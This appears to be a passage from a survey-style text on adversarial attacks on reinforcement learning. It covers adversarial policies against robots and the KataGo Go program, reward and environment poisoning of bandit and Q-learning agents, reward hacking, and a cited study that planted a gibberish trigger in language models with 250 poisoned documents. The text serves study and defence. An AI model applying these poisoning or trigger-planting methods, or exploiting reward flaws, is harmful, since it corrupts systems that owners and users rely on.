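False lane markings are harder to classify. NIST illustrated the announcement of its January 2024 taxonomy with a driverless car that stray markings had misled into steering towards oncoming traffic, and called this an evasion attack. But the attacker has changed the road itself, and the camera records it accurately. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) say in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* that observation attacks and environment attacks are generally difficult to tell apart.

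A thought experiment helps. Leave the paint where it is, but give the car an accurate map of the road, and see whether the harm disappears. In the notation of the MDP, the state has two parts, the physical situation $g$ (the road, the traffic and the car's position) and the paint $m$. The camera image depends on both. If the paint has no influence on how the car moves or on what counts as a crash, then

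$$P(g' \mid g, m, a) = P(g' \mid g, a)$$

and the reward does not depend on $m$ either. The paint can then do harm only by misleading the car's perception, and a car that relies on the map is safe. Oil on the road fails this test. A car that knows exactly where the oil lies can slow down in time, but it cannot get its grip back.

By this test, painting false markings is usually an evasion attack, like putting stickers on the stop sign. The attacker in the state-adversarial MDP can choose a new false state at every step. The painter is weaker, because one pattern has to work from every position from which the car sees it.

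If other drivers also follow the painted markings, traffic really does move into another lane, and a car that relies on its map may meet it head-on. The paint is then an attack on both perception and the environment. Its classification therefore depends on whether other drivers follow the markings, which can't be determined from a photograph of the road.

### Opponents trained against one victim

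Other agents, such as other drivers, can also carry out an attack. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make a particular victim fail using only legal moves. Gleave and colleagues proposed this threat model because most real attackers cannot directly edit what their victim sees. A pedestrian can change a car's camera image only by moving, and a trader can place orders on an exchange but cannot change other people's.

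Their attacker trains against a frozen victim, whose policy no longer changes. They argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing the victim reduces the game to an ordinary MDP for the attacker, as in Zhang and colleagues' learned observation attack, but here the attacker makes legal moves instead of supplying false states. For the victim, the opponent is part of the transitions, so an adversarial policy resembles a dynamics attack in which $\mathcal{P}$ contains every response a legal opponent could produce.

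The victims played simulated contests between two robots, most of them humanoid. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its parameters, and it received a reward only at the end of each contest.

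In "You Shall Not Pass", the victim is a runner who tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play stopped the runner in 47% of contests. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86% while lying contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out never stood up either. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did.

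Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they were confused by an opponent unlike any they had met. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did nothing. These won less than 1% of contests in sumo and "You Shall Not Pass", so unfamiliarity alone did not defeat the victims in those games. It explains more of the results in the shoot-out, where such opponents won up to half the time.

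In the most informative test, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed reading in place of the blocker's real position, as if the blocker had never left its starting pose. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | At most 1% |

Losing sight of the blocker hurts the runner against an ordinary opponent but protects it against an adversarial one. The adversarial blocker is just as much a physical obstacle when the runner cannot see it, so it must do its damage through what the runner perceives, even though it acts in the physical world. This experiment is a version of the map test for road markings and gives the same answer.

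Attackers did much worse in sumo with four-legged robots than with humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, with 15 joint positions instead of 24. But the comparison involves only two kinds of body, which also differ in how easily they fall over.

Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But a runner retrained only on the attacker played much worse against ordinary blockers. A runner retrained on both did better, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. Retraining had apparently blocked the purely perceptual attack, but the new attackers used physical contact, lying flat and tripping the runner.

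### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid victims played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it.

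KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. More search makes KataGo stronger. The amount of search is usually measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

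The attacker could only place stones or pass. It had gray-box access: it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. Its own network started with random weights and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions, then strong ones using more and more search. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's.

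The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. If both players pass, the game ends, and the rules for computer Go count the board as it stands. KataGo had left a few doomed enemy stones inside its territory, so it got no points for that area. Human players would normally remove such stones before counting. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU days (days on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of what KataGo's own training took. A simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon defeated this attacker completely.

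Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new "cyclic" attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the ring is captured, too late to prevent it. The attacker took 2,223 GPU days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

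| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. Search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

People can use the same attack. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker was less successful against other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.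 Those rates are low, but both programs are superhuman and the attacker loses to human amateurs.

### Defences tried in Go

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

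Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied defences more systematically. They first had to say what robustness means here. For images, one can ask whether a classifier withstands every change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Go has no such $\varepsilon$, because the rules already permit every move that the attacker makes. Tseng and colleagues instead asked three things of a robust program:

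- It should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid.
- An attacker should need a great deal of computing power to learn how to beat it.
- More search during the game should let it overcome its weaknesses.

They tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of practising from cyclic positions, which had continued to grow. The second, iterated training, alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the victim to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defended program.

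| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
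| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then forbids it from taking one back. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training its victim, and training the new attacker against the iterated program took less than 5%.

The defences still helped. The new attacker against the iterated program almost stopped winning when the victim searched more, and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the project, reports that the cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute compared with finding it. But the programs learned to handle only the rings they had practised on, and lost to rings of a different size or with different stones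 inside, although a human finds all of these about equally easy.

The transformer result is good but not perfect evidence against one explanation, that convolutional networks process the board too locally to track a ring around it. The transformer program was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters ring-shaped groups, and rings vary too much for a few examples to cover them.

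A later network that mixes both designs looks more promising, though it was tested against a fixed attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested networks against the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost 23.9% of the games, compared with 70.4% for a convolutional network. KataGo's retrained versions had also done well against the original attacker until somebody trained a new one against them.

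The problem also occurs outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a similar test in the fighting game Street Fighter, on policies trained with several methods designed for two-player competition. In every case, an opponent trained against the frozen policy eventually won more than half of their games.

### An attacker or a better player?

Winning alone does not make an opponent an attacker, since any opponent that wins has found some weakness. Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between exploiting one victim and playing well in general. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and a win counts 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average, while a perfect player, who chooses each option a third of the time, gains nothing. But the opponent who always plays paper loses every round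 to anyone who always plays scissors.

Game theorists call the victim's weakness its exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the result of perfect play:

$$E(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_v) - u^{\star}$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy, $\pi_\alpha$ is the opponent's, $u$ is the opponent's average gain, and $u^{\star}$ is what the opponent would gain if both sides played perfectly. In the example, $E$ is 1/4. Nobody can compute $E$ for Go, but an adversarial policy gives a lower bound on it.

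Exploitability measures the victim's weakness and reveals little about the opponent. The Street Fighter result proves that the frozen policies have weaknesses, but either a specialist or a generally stronger player could win more than half the games against them. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by looking for a cycle. Their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Differences in general skill alone cannot produce this cycle. They also track how much computation the attacker uses, because with enough of it one could "attack" KataGo simply by training a better Go program.

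A match in July 2026 shows the other case. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. Shin had a head start of two stones, and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. Shin also beats other people, so the results don't form a circle in which each player beats the next. The expert on Wang and colleagues' team won while giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, which no one could do by playing ordinary Go well.

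That expert also shows that the test applies only to strategies, not to the people or programs that use them, since someone who can use the cyclic trick may also play well in other ways and beat amateurs. The distinction is also a matter of degree, since Shin studied KataGo for months beforehand and human players routinely prepare for a particular rival. A circle is good evidence that a strategy exploits a specific flaw, but whether using that strategy counts as an attack in the security sense depends on what the victim's owner was relying on the system to do.

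Cooperative tasks need a different test because a partner can cause failure just by refusing to help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that ordinary adversarial training produced this kind of sabotage, which reveals nothing about the victim. Its method only allows adversaries whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. One such adversary reduced the score in a shared task from 240 to 4.6. The victim had learned to assume that two agents always pass each other clockwise, and when its partner did not, each waited for the other to move. Driving is also partly cooperative. Even an ideal car has to give way to a driver who is willing to crash, so losing to such a driver does not prove the car is flawed.

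### Natural images that fool classifiers

The closest counterpart among attacks on classifiers is searching for natural, unedited images that a classifier gets wrong. Gleave and colleagues note that earlier researchers had pointed out this option. An adversarial policy also stays within what the victim might legitimately encounter. In both cases, a natural input can still be unusual, just as a goalkeeper lying in a heap or a huge ring of stones is possible but rare.

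Part of the attack on KataGo is a classification error: the network misjudges which stones will survive when the board contains a ring. On positions from the original attack, Ju and colleagues found that the error in predicting who would own each point was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Their test games also began with the ring in place, so the results show how well a program recognises and handles the danger, not whether an attacker could lead it into that position.

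An attacker must first lead a Go program into a position it misjudges, whereas someone who finds a misleading photograph can show it to a classifier straight away. The cyclic attacker needs KataGo to build the ring, one move at a time, and so has to know how KataGo will respond. This also makes testing harder than it is for a classifier, whose owner can collect difficult photographs and reuse them on each new version. A retrained Go program plays differently and reaches different positions, so a collection of positions that defeated the old version may not include the ones to which an attacker can lead the new one.

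## Corrupting rewards and environments during learning

In the poisoning problem of Cinà and colleagues, the attacker adds or alters some examples, and the clean examples stay the same whatever the attacker does. An agent that learns while it acts has no such fixed set. Write $\mathcal{D}_t$ for its experience after $t$ steps and $\pi_t$ for the policy it has learned from that experience. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad \mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \mathcal{D}_t \cup \{(s_t, a_t, r_t + \delta_t, s_{t+1})\}$$

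where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change to the reward. A corrupted reward changes the policy, the new policy picks different actions, and those actions determine the next experience.

Reward poisoning alters the rewards an agent learns from, and environment poisoning alters the transitions it experiences while learning. Many systems take their rewards from users' clicks, purchases or ratings, so an attacker may be able to corrupt them without breaking into the system. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a 2016 chatbot that Twitter users deliberately taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks.

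### Forcing a bad choice in a bandit task

The effect is easiest to see in a bandit task, where the state never changes and a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, seeing a reward only for the option it chose. For example, a news site might choose which article to show and count clicks as reward. The learner has to try every option often enough to judge it, but it earns less reward when it tries a poor one. A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the option is tried more often.

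Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can subtract any amount $\alpha_t$ before the learner sees the reward. The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing option $K$, which is not the best. Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a UCB learner chooses it in at least

$$T - (K-1)\Big(2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T\Big)$$

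of $T$ rounds, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\Delta_0$ is a safety margin that the attacker sets. With $\Delta_0$ about as large as $\sigma$, and ignoring very slowly growing factors, the total corruption is of order

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\alpha_t| \;\sim\; \Big(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i + \sigma K\Big)\log T$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which option $i$ is really better than the target. The learner makes the bad choice almost every time, and the attacker's cost grows only with the logarithm of time.

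Take two options worth 0.9 and 0.5 per round. The attacker subtracts 0.6 whenever the learner picks the better one, so that it looks worth 0.3. The learner now faces an ordinary bandit task in which the worse option leads by 0.2. The standard bound for UCB1, the best-known version of the rule, is that it picks an inferior option about $8 \ln T / \Delta^2$ times at most on average, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two. For a million rounds,

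$$\frac{8 \ln 10^6}{0.2^2} \approx 2{,}760$$

The attacker therefore corrupts about 2,760 rounds, or 0.28% of all rounds, and changes the rewards by about 1,660 in total. The learner loses 0.4 in each of the other 997,000 or so rounds, almost 400,000 altogether. Over ten million rounds, the attacker would need only about 460 more corruptions. If the rewards are clicks, which can't go below zero, the attacker can achieve the same effect by deleting two out of three clicks on the better option.

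The attacker needs to change few rewards because it lowers them only when the learner tries the better option, and the learner soon stops trying it. Raising the worse option's reward would also work, but the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

This worked example assumes that the attacker knows the true averages, but in Jun and colleagues' theorem the attacker estimates them from the rewards it observes. In one simulation with ten million rounds, their attack made a UCB learner choose the worse of two options in all but two rounds. Without the attack, the learner chose that option 156 times.

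*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average extra loss per round, compared with always choosing the single best option, shrinks towards zero. The amount of tampering the attacker needs per round also shrinks towards zero, and the paper proves that no attack that works without knowing the victim's algorithm can do fundamentally better. The attacker relies on the same guarantee that makes these algorithms attractive, which is that the learner will settle on whichever option looks best. An attacker can also exploit this by tampering with actions instead of rewards. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020), the attacker secretly replaces the learner's choice with the worst option, and the total tampering needed again grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

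### Fake ratings

In practice, few attackers can rewrite every reward in every round. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, point out that an attacker can open fake accounts and post restaurant ratings within the permitted range, but cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers.

Suppose the better option in the example has 100 genuine ratings averaging 0.9. Adding 200 fake ratings of zero lowers the average to 0.3. The fakes also count as tries, so they shrink the bonus that would have led the learner to try the option again. Zeng and colleagues prove that once an option has $N$ ratings and its average is far enough below the target's, a UCB learner will probably not choose it again before round $\exp(N\delta_0^2)$, where $\delta_0$ is a margin set by the attacker. One batch of fakes for each competing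 option can therefore be enough for the whole run, and the number of fakes becomes a vanishing share of the rounds as the run gets longer. Their proof requires the lowest permitted rating to be clearly below the target option's true average, because otherwise the fakes could not pull a competitor's average below the target's.

### Is this cheaper than poisoning a fixed dataset?

The fairest test keeps the task the same and changes only the source of the data. Suppose a learner receives a stored log of a million rounds, half for each option, and picks the option with the higher average. To make the better option look worth 0.3, the attacker has to lower 500,000 rewards by 0.6 on average, a total change of 300,000. A total change of about 1,660 was enough against the learner that gathers its own data, and the difference comes entirely from the feedback between that learner's choices and its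 data.

Poisoning fixed data can take few samples, as some targeted attacks on classifiers show. Language models, which also train on fixed data, provide stronger evidence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger phrase that made them produce gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, far less than the 0.28% of rounds in the bandit example. The number of poisoned documents needed also stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew, so it grew more slowly than a logarithm.

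However, the 250 documents leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact, while the bandit attack changes what the learner does in 99.7% of rounds. The nearest equivalent to the bandit attack for classifiers is indiscriminate poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues doubted could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

A likely reason both attacks need little tampering is that the learner sees little evidence that contradicts the poison. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it. In the bandit task, the learner would see plenty of contrary evidence if it kept trying the better option, but the attack stops it from doing so.

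### Policy poisoning of stored data

In a full MDP, an action has later consequences, so the attacker has to change the estimated value of whole courses of action. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) begins with a learner that trains on stored records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates rewards $\hat R$ and transitions $\hat P$ from the records, then computes the best policy under those estimates.

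The attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change from the original rewards $\mathbf{r}^0$ that makes the learner adopt it:

$$\min_{\mathbf{r}, \hat R, Q} \|\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{r}^0\|_p \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

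Here $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average of the altered rewards for action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and following the target policy afterwards. The last line makes the target action best in every state by a margin $\varepsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the whole change. With $p = 1$ it adds up the sizes of the changes to all records, and with $p = \infty$ it takes the largest.

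This is a convex problem, so standard software finds the exact optimum, and Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for every target policy. Let $G$ be the largest amount by which any competing action beats the target action in the clean data, plus $\varepsilon$. With $T$ records, and at least $n$ for every combination of state and action, the cost of the best attack satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,G\,n^{1/p} \;\le\; \|\mathbf{r}^* - \mathbf{r}^0\|_p \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,G\,T^{1/p}$$

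For $p = 1$, the lower bound grows in proportion to $n$. As with the stored bandit log, the attacker's total cost therefore rises in proportion to the log's length, provided the log keeps covering every action.

Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states, described by four records, in which staying put earns 1 and moving earns 0. The attacker wants the learner to keep moving, with a margin of 1, and the best attack swaps the rewards for staying and moving. For $p = 2$ the size of this change is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, which lies between the bounds of 0.1 and 3.8. In a larger example, the learner steers a simulated vehicle, and the attack sends it to a different destination. The changes to 400 rewards had a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves.

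The attacker in these results has the complete dataset, knows how the learner works and can set any reward to any value. This closely resembles changing labels in a classifier's training data, except that a reward also affects the value of earlier states. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later attack on the stored data used to train deep networks. The attack requires no knowledge of the learner and makes good strategies in the data look poor and poor ones look good.

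### Teaching a policy by altering rewards or transitions

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, let the attacker change either the rewards or the way the world responds. Their agents maximise $\rho$, the average reward per step over an unlimited time. For rewards, the attacker solves

$$\min_{R} \|R - \bar R\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

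where $\bar R$ is the original reward function and $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the target policy with its action in one state $s$ replaced by $a$. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that beating these close neighbours is enough to beat every other policy. With 100 states and two actions, this leaves 100 comparisons in place of $2^{100} - 1$.

The cost depends on how inferior the target policy was to begin with. For each state and action, define

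$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the neighbouring policy spends in $s$, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. An advantage that comes from a rarely visited state therefore takes a larger change to cancel. The cheapest attack costs between $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\chi\|_\infty$ and $\|\chi\|_p$, where $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the next-state probabilities of different states and actions overlap. The attack on rewards is always possible.

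For transitions, the attacker minimises $\|P - \bar P\|_p$ under the same condition on $\rho$, and must keep each probability at or above a small fixed fraction of its original value. This problem is harder because changing $P$ also changes how often the agent visits each state. It may also have no solution. If every state and action earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success and, when it holds, an upper bound on the size of the change needed. The attack in their proof leaves the target actions unchanged and makes competing actions lead more often to the worst state. In their four-state test, changing the transitions could not produce a margin above 0.85, while changing the rewards worked at every margin they tried.

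When the agent learns as it goes, the cheapest one-time change can be expensive. If it alters the reward for a target action, the attacker has to pay every time the agent obeys. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target actions untouched and make only the other actions worse, just as the bandit attacker lowers only the better option. For a learner with expected regret $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the expected number of steps on which it disobeys is at most

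$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{Reg}(T) + 2\|V^{\pi^\dagger}\|_\infty\Big)$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share $\mu(s)$ for any neighbouring policy, and $V^{\pi^\dagger}$ measures how much better or worse than average each starting state is. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, both disobedience and the attacker's cost per step fade towards zero.

The attacker needs to know the original MDP but not the agent's algorithm. The proofs also assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out tasks with irreversible failures such as a crash.

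The dynamics attacks in the previous section change the environment after the policy has been trained. In the attacks covered here, the environment is altered during training, so the agent learns a policy that suits the altered environment. If training stops there, the agent uses that policy in the real environment. An agent that keeps learning after the attack ends may recover.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

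So far the attacker has fixed the altered world in advance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues let the attacker watch the agent learn and choose each change accordingly. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns $Q_t(s,a)$ and updates one entry after each step. The attacker sees the whole table, knows the MDP and may change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The attack rule $\phi$ should minimise the number of steps on which the table disagrees with the target policy:

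$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}[Q_t \notin \mathcal{Q}^\dagger], \qquad |\delta_t| \le \Delta$$

where $\mathcal{Q}^\dagger$ is the set of tables that would make the agent follow the target.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that, if the agent keeps trying every action and its updates shrink at a suitable rate, every entry eventually stays within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its correct value. This gives a limit below which poisoning fails. The car at the stop sign shows how it works. On the approach, braking is worth 8 and driving on is worth −1, a gap of 9. At the line, driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 8, a gap of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorems give three thresholds:

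- If $\Delta$ is below $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) \times 2 = 0.1$, the car eventually learns the right policy in spite of the attack.
- If $\Delta$ is below $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) \times 9 = 0.45$, the attacker can't make the car drive straight through in the long run, though it may learn something else that is wrong.
- If $\Delta$ is above $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma) \times 9 = 8.55$, the attacker can make it drive straight through on all but a finite number of steps.

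The theorems leave a wide gap between 0.45 and 8.55. In a task this small one can work out the true threshold directly, and it is about 3.1.

Watching the learner mainly saves time. An attacker with a fixed rule has to wait for the agent to wander into each state where its behaviour should change, and in some worlds that wait grows exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attack uses rewards to lead the agent there. It starts with the target state farthest from the start, changes the agent's preferred action there, and then leads the agent to the next one without disturbing what it has already taught. If $\Delta$ is large enough, the expected number of disobedient steps is at most

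$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\epsilon} + \frac{|A|}{1-\epsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\epsilon}\Big)^{k} D$$

for $k$ target states, episodes of at most $H$ steps and an agent that acts at random with probability $\epsilon$. $D$ is the longest expected journey between two states when the agent takes the best route. The bound is exponential in $k$, so the attack is only fast when the attacker cares about a few states.

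In a chain of five states, a fixed attack with a limit of $\Delta = 0.2$ needed about 9,430 steps on average to enforce its target, while the adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$ needed about 30. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack under the same generous limit, on chains of increasing length. The number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the best fixed attack, but linearly for the adaptive attack. With a tight limit of 0.1, the adaptive attack had no advantage.

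### Newer attacks and defences

Later attacks require less knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an attack in which the attacker initially knows neither the environment nor the victim's algorithm, and proves that it nearly matches the best white-box attack. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) shows that corrupting rewards on a small fraction of training steps can make agents with neural networks learn poor policies. These attacks worked on several standard algorithms, including DQN, in classic control tasks and with simulated robots. Attackers can also poison reward models trained on human judgements by corrupting those judgements, as the next section describes.

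Some tasks are hard to attack through reward poisoning even when the learner has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. Suppose the only feature is how hard a car brakes, and the attacker wants the car to brake at half force. A weighted sum gives half force a reward exactly midway between those for no force and full force, so no choice of weights makes it the best of the three. The paper turns this idea into a test, which searches for rewards of limited size that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged and make those actions best by the largest possible margin $\epsilon^*$. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the amount of corruption the attacker needs per episode shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, there is at least one standard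 learner for which it does not.

They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training networks to represent each task in linear form. The attack achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases the test had labelled vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it had labelled robust. But the same task could receive either label, depending on the representation a training run produced, so a robust label does not guarantee that the underlying task is safe.

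Zhang, Ma and colleagues' thresholds suggest that developers can build a defence into the reward by making the gap between the best action and the others large. This helps if the attacker can change rewards only up to a fixed amount, such as the range of a rating scale, but not if scaling up the rewards also lets the attacker make larger changes unnoticed.

Another approach is to train against an attacker. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience without changing their parameters, and trains a dedicated attacker for each practice task. Some bandit algorithms are proven to resist corrupted rewards, but according to Zeng and colleagues, those proofs usually assume an attacker who must decide on the corruption before seeing the learner's choice. The attacks above depend on seeing that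 choice. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* left defence against its own attack as an open problem.

### Reward hacking

An agent can also learn bad behaviour from a bad reward when nobody has tampered with anything. In reward hacking, it exploits a flaw in the reward to score well without doing what its designers wanted. If the car's collision sensor is broken, for example, a crash in training might earn 0 instead of −100. Driving straight through is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8 from braking first, so the car learns to ignore stop signs.

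An attacker who deleted the crash reports would produce the same training data as a careless designer who left out the crash penalty, so the learner could not tell the two cases apart. Zhang, Ma and colleagues' limit of 0.1 also holds for any sequence of changes below that size, whether an attacker or a designer causes them. The missing crash penalty is a change of 100, so the guarantee doesn't cover it in either case.

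The remedy depends on whether an attacker or an accidental fault is corrupting the reward. Protecting the link between sensor and learner would stop the attacker but would not fix a broken sensor. Repairing the sensor would remove the accidental fault permanently, while an attacker could target another part of the system. An attacker can also choose which policy the agent learns, whereas an accidental fault affects the policy by chance.

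Fake ratings combine a flawed design assumption with a deliberate attack. The system records and averages the ratings correctly, but its designer assumed that they reflect real customers' satisfaction, and an outsider exploits that assumption. If reward poisoning means that an attacker chose the corruption, the term covers fake ratings but not the broken sensor.

### Adversarial cheap talk

The remaining case has an attacker who touches neither the rewards nor the transitions. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) allow the attacker only to add a message $m = f(s)$ to what the agent observes. The agent still sees the true state in full, and the message has no effect on the world:

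$$P(s' \mid s, m, a) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(s, m, a) = R(s, a)$$

The attacker can't see the agent's actions or parameters, and the rule $f$ stays the same throughout training. Lu and colleagues compare this to renting an electronic billboard that appears in the background of a driverless car's training data.

They prove that the attack can't affect an agent that stores its policy in a table, provided that the table starts out treating all messages alike. Each state always comes with the same message, so the agent learns what it would have learned without messages, only with the states labelled differently. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the output for others, and an attacker can choose messages that make these side effects harmful.

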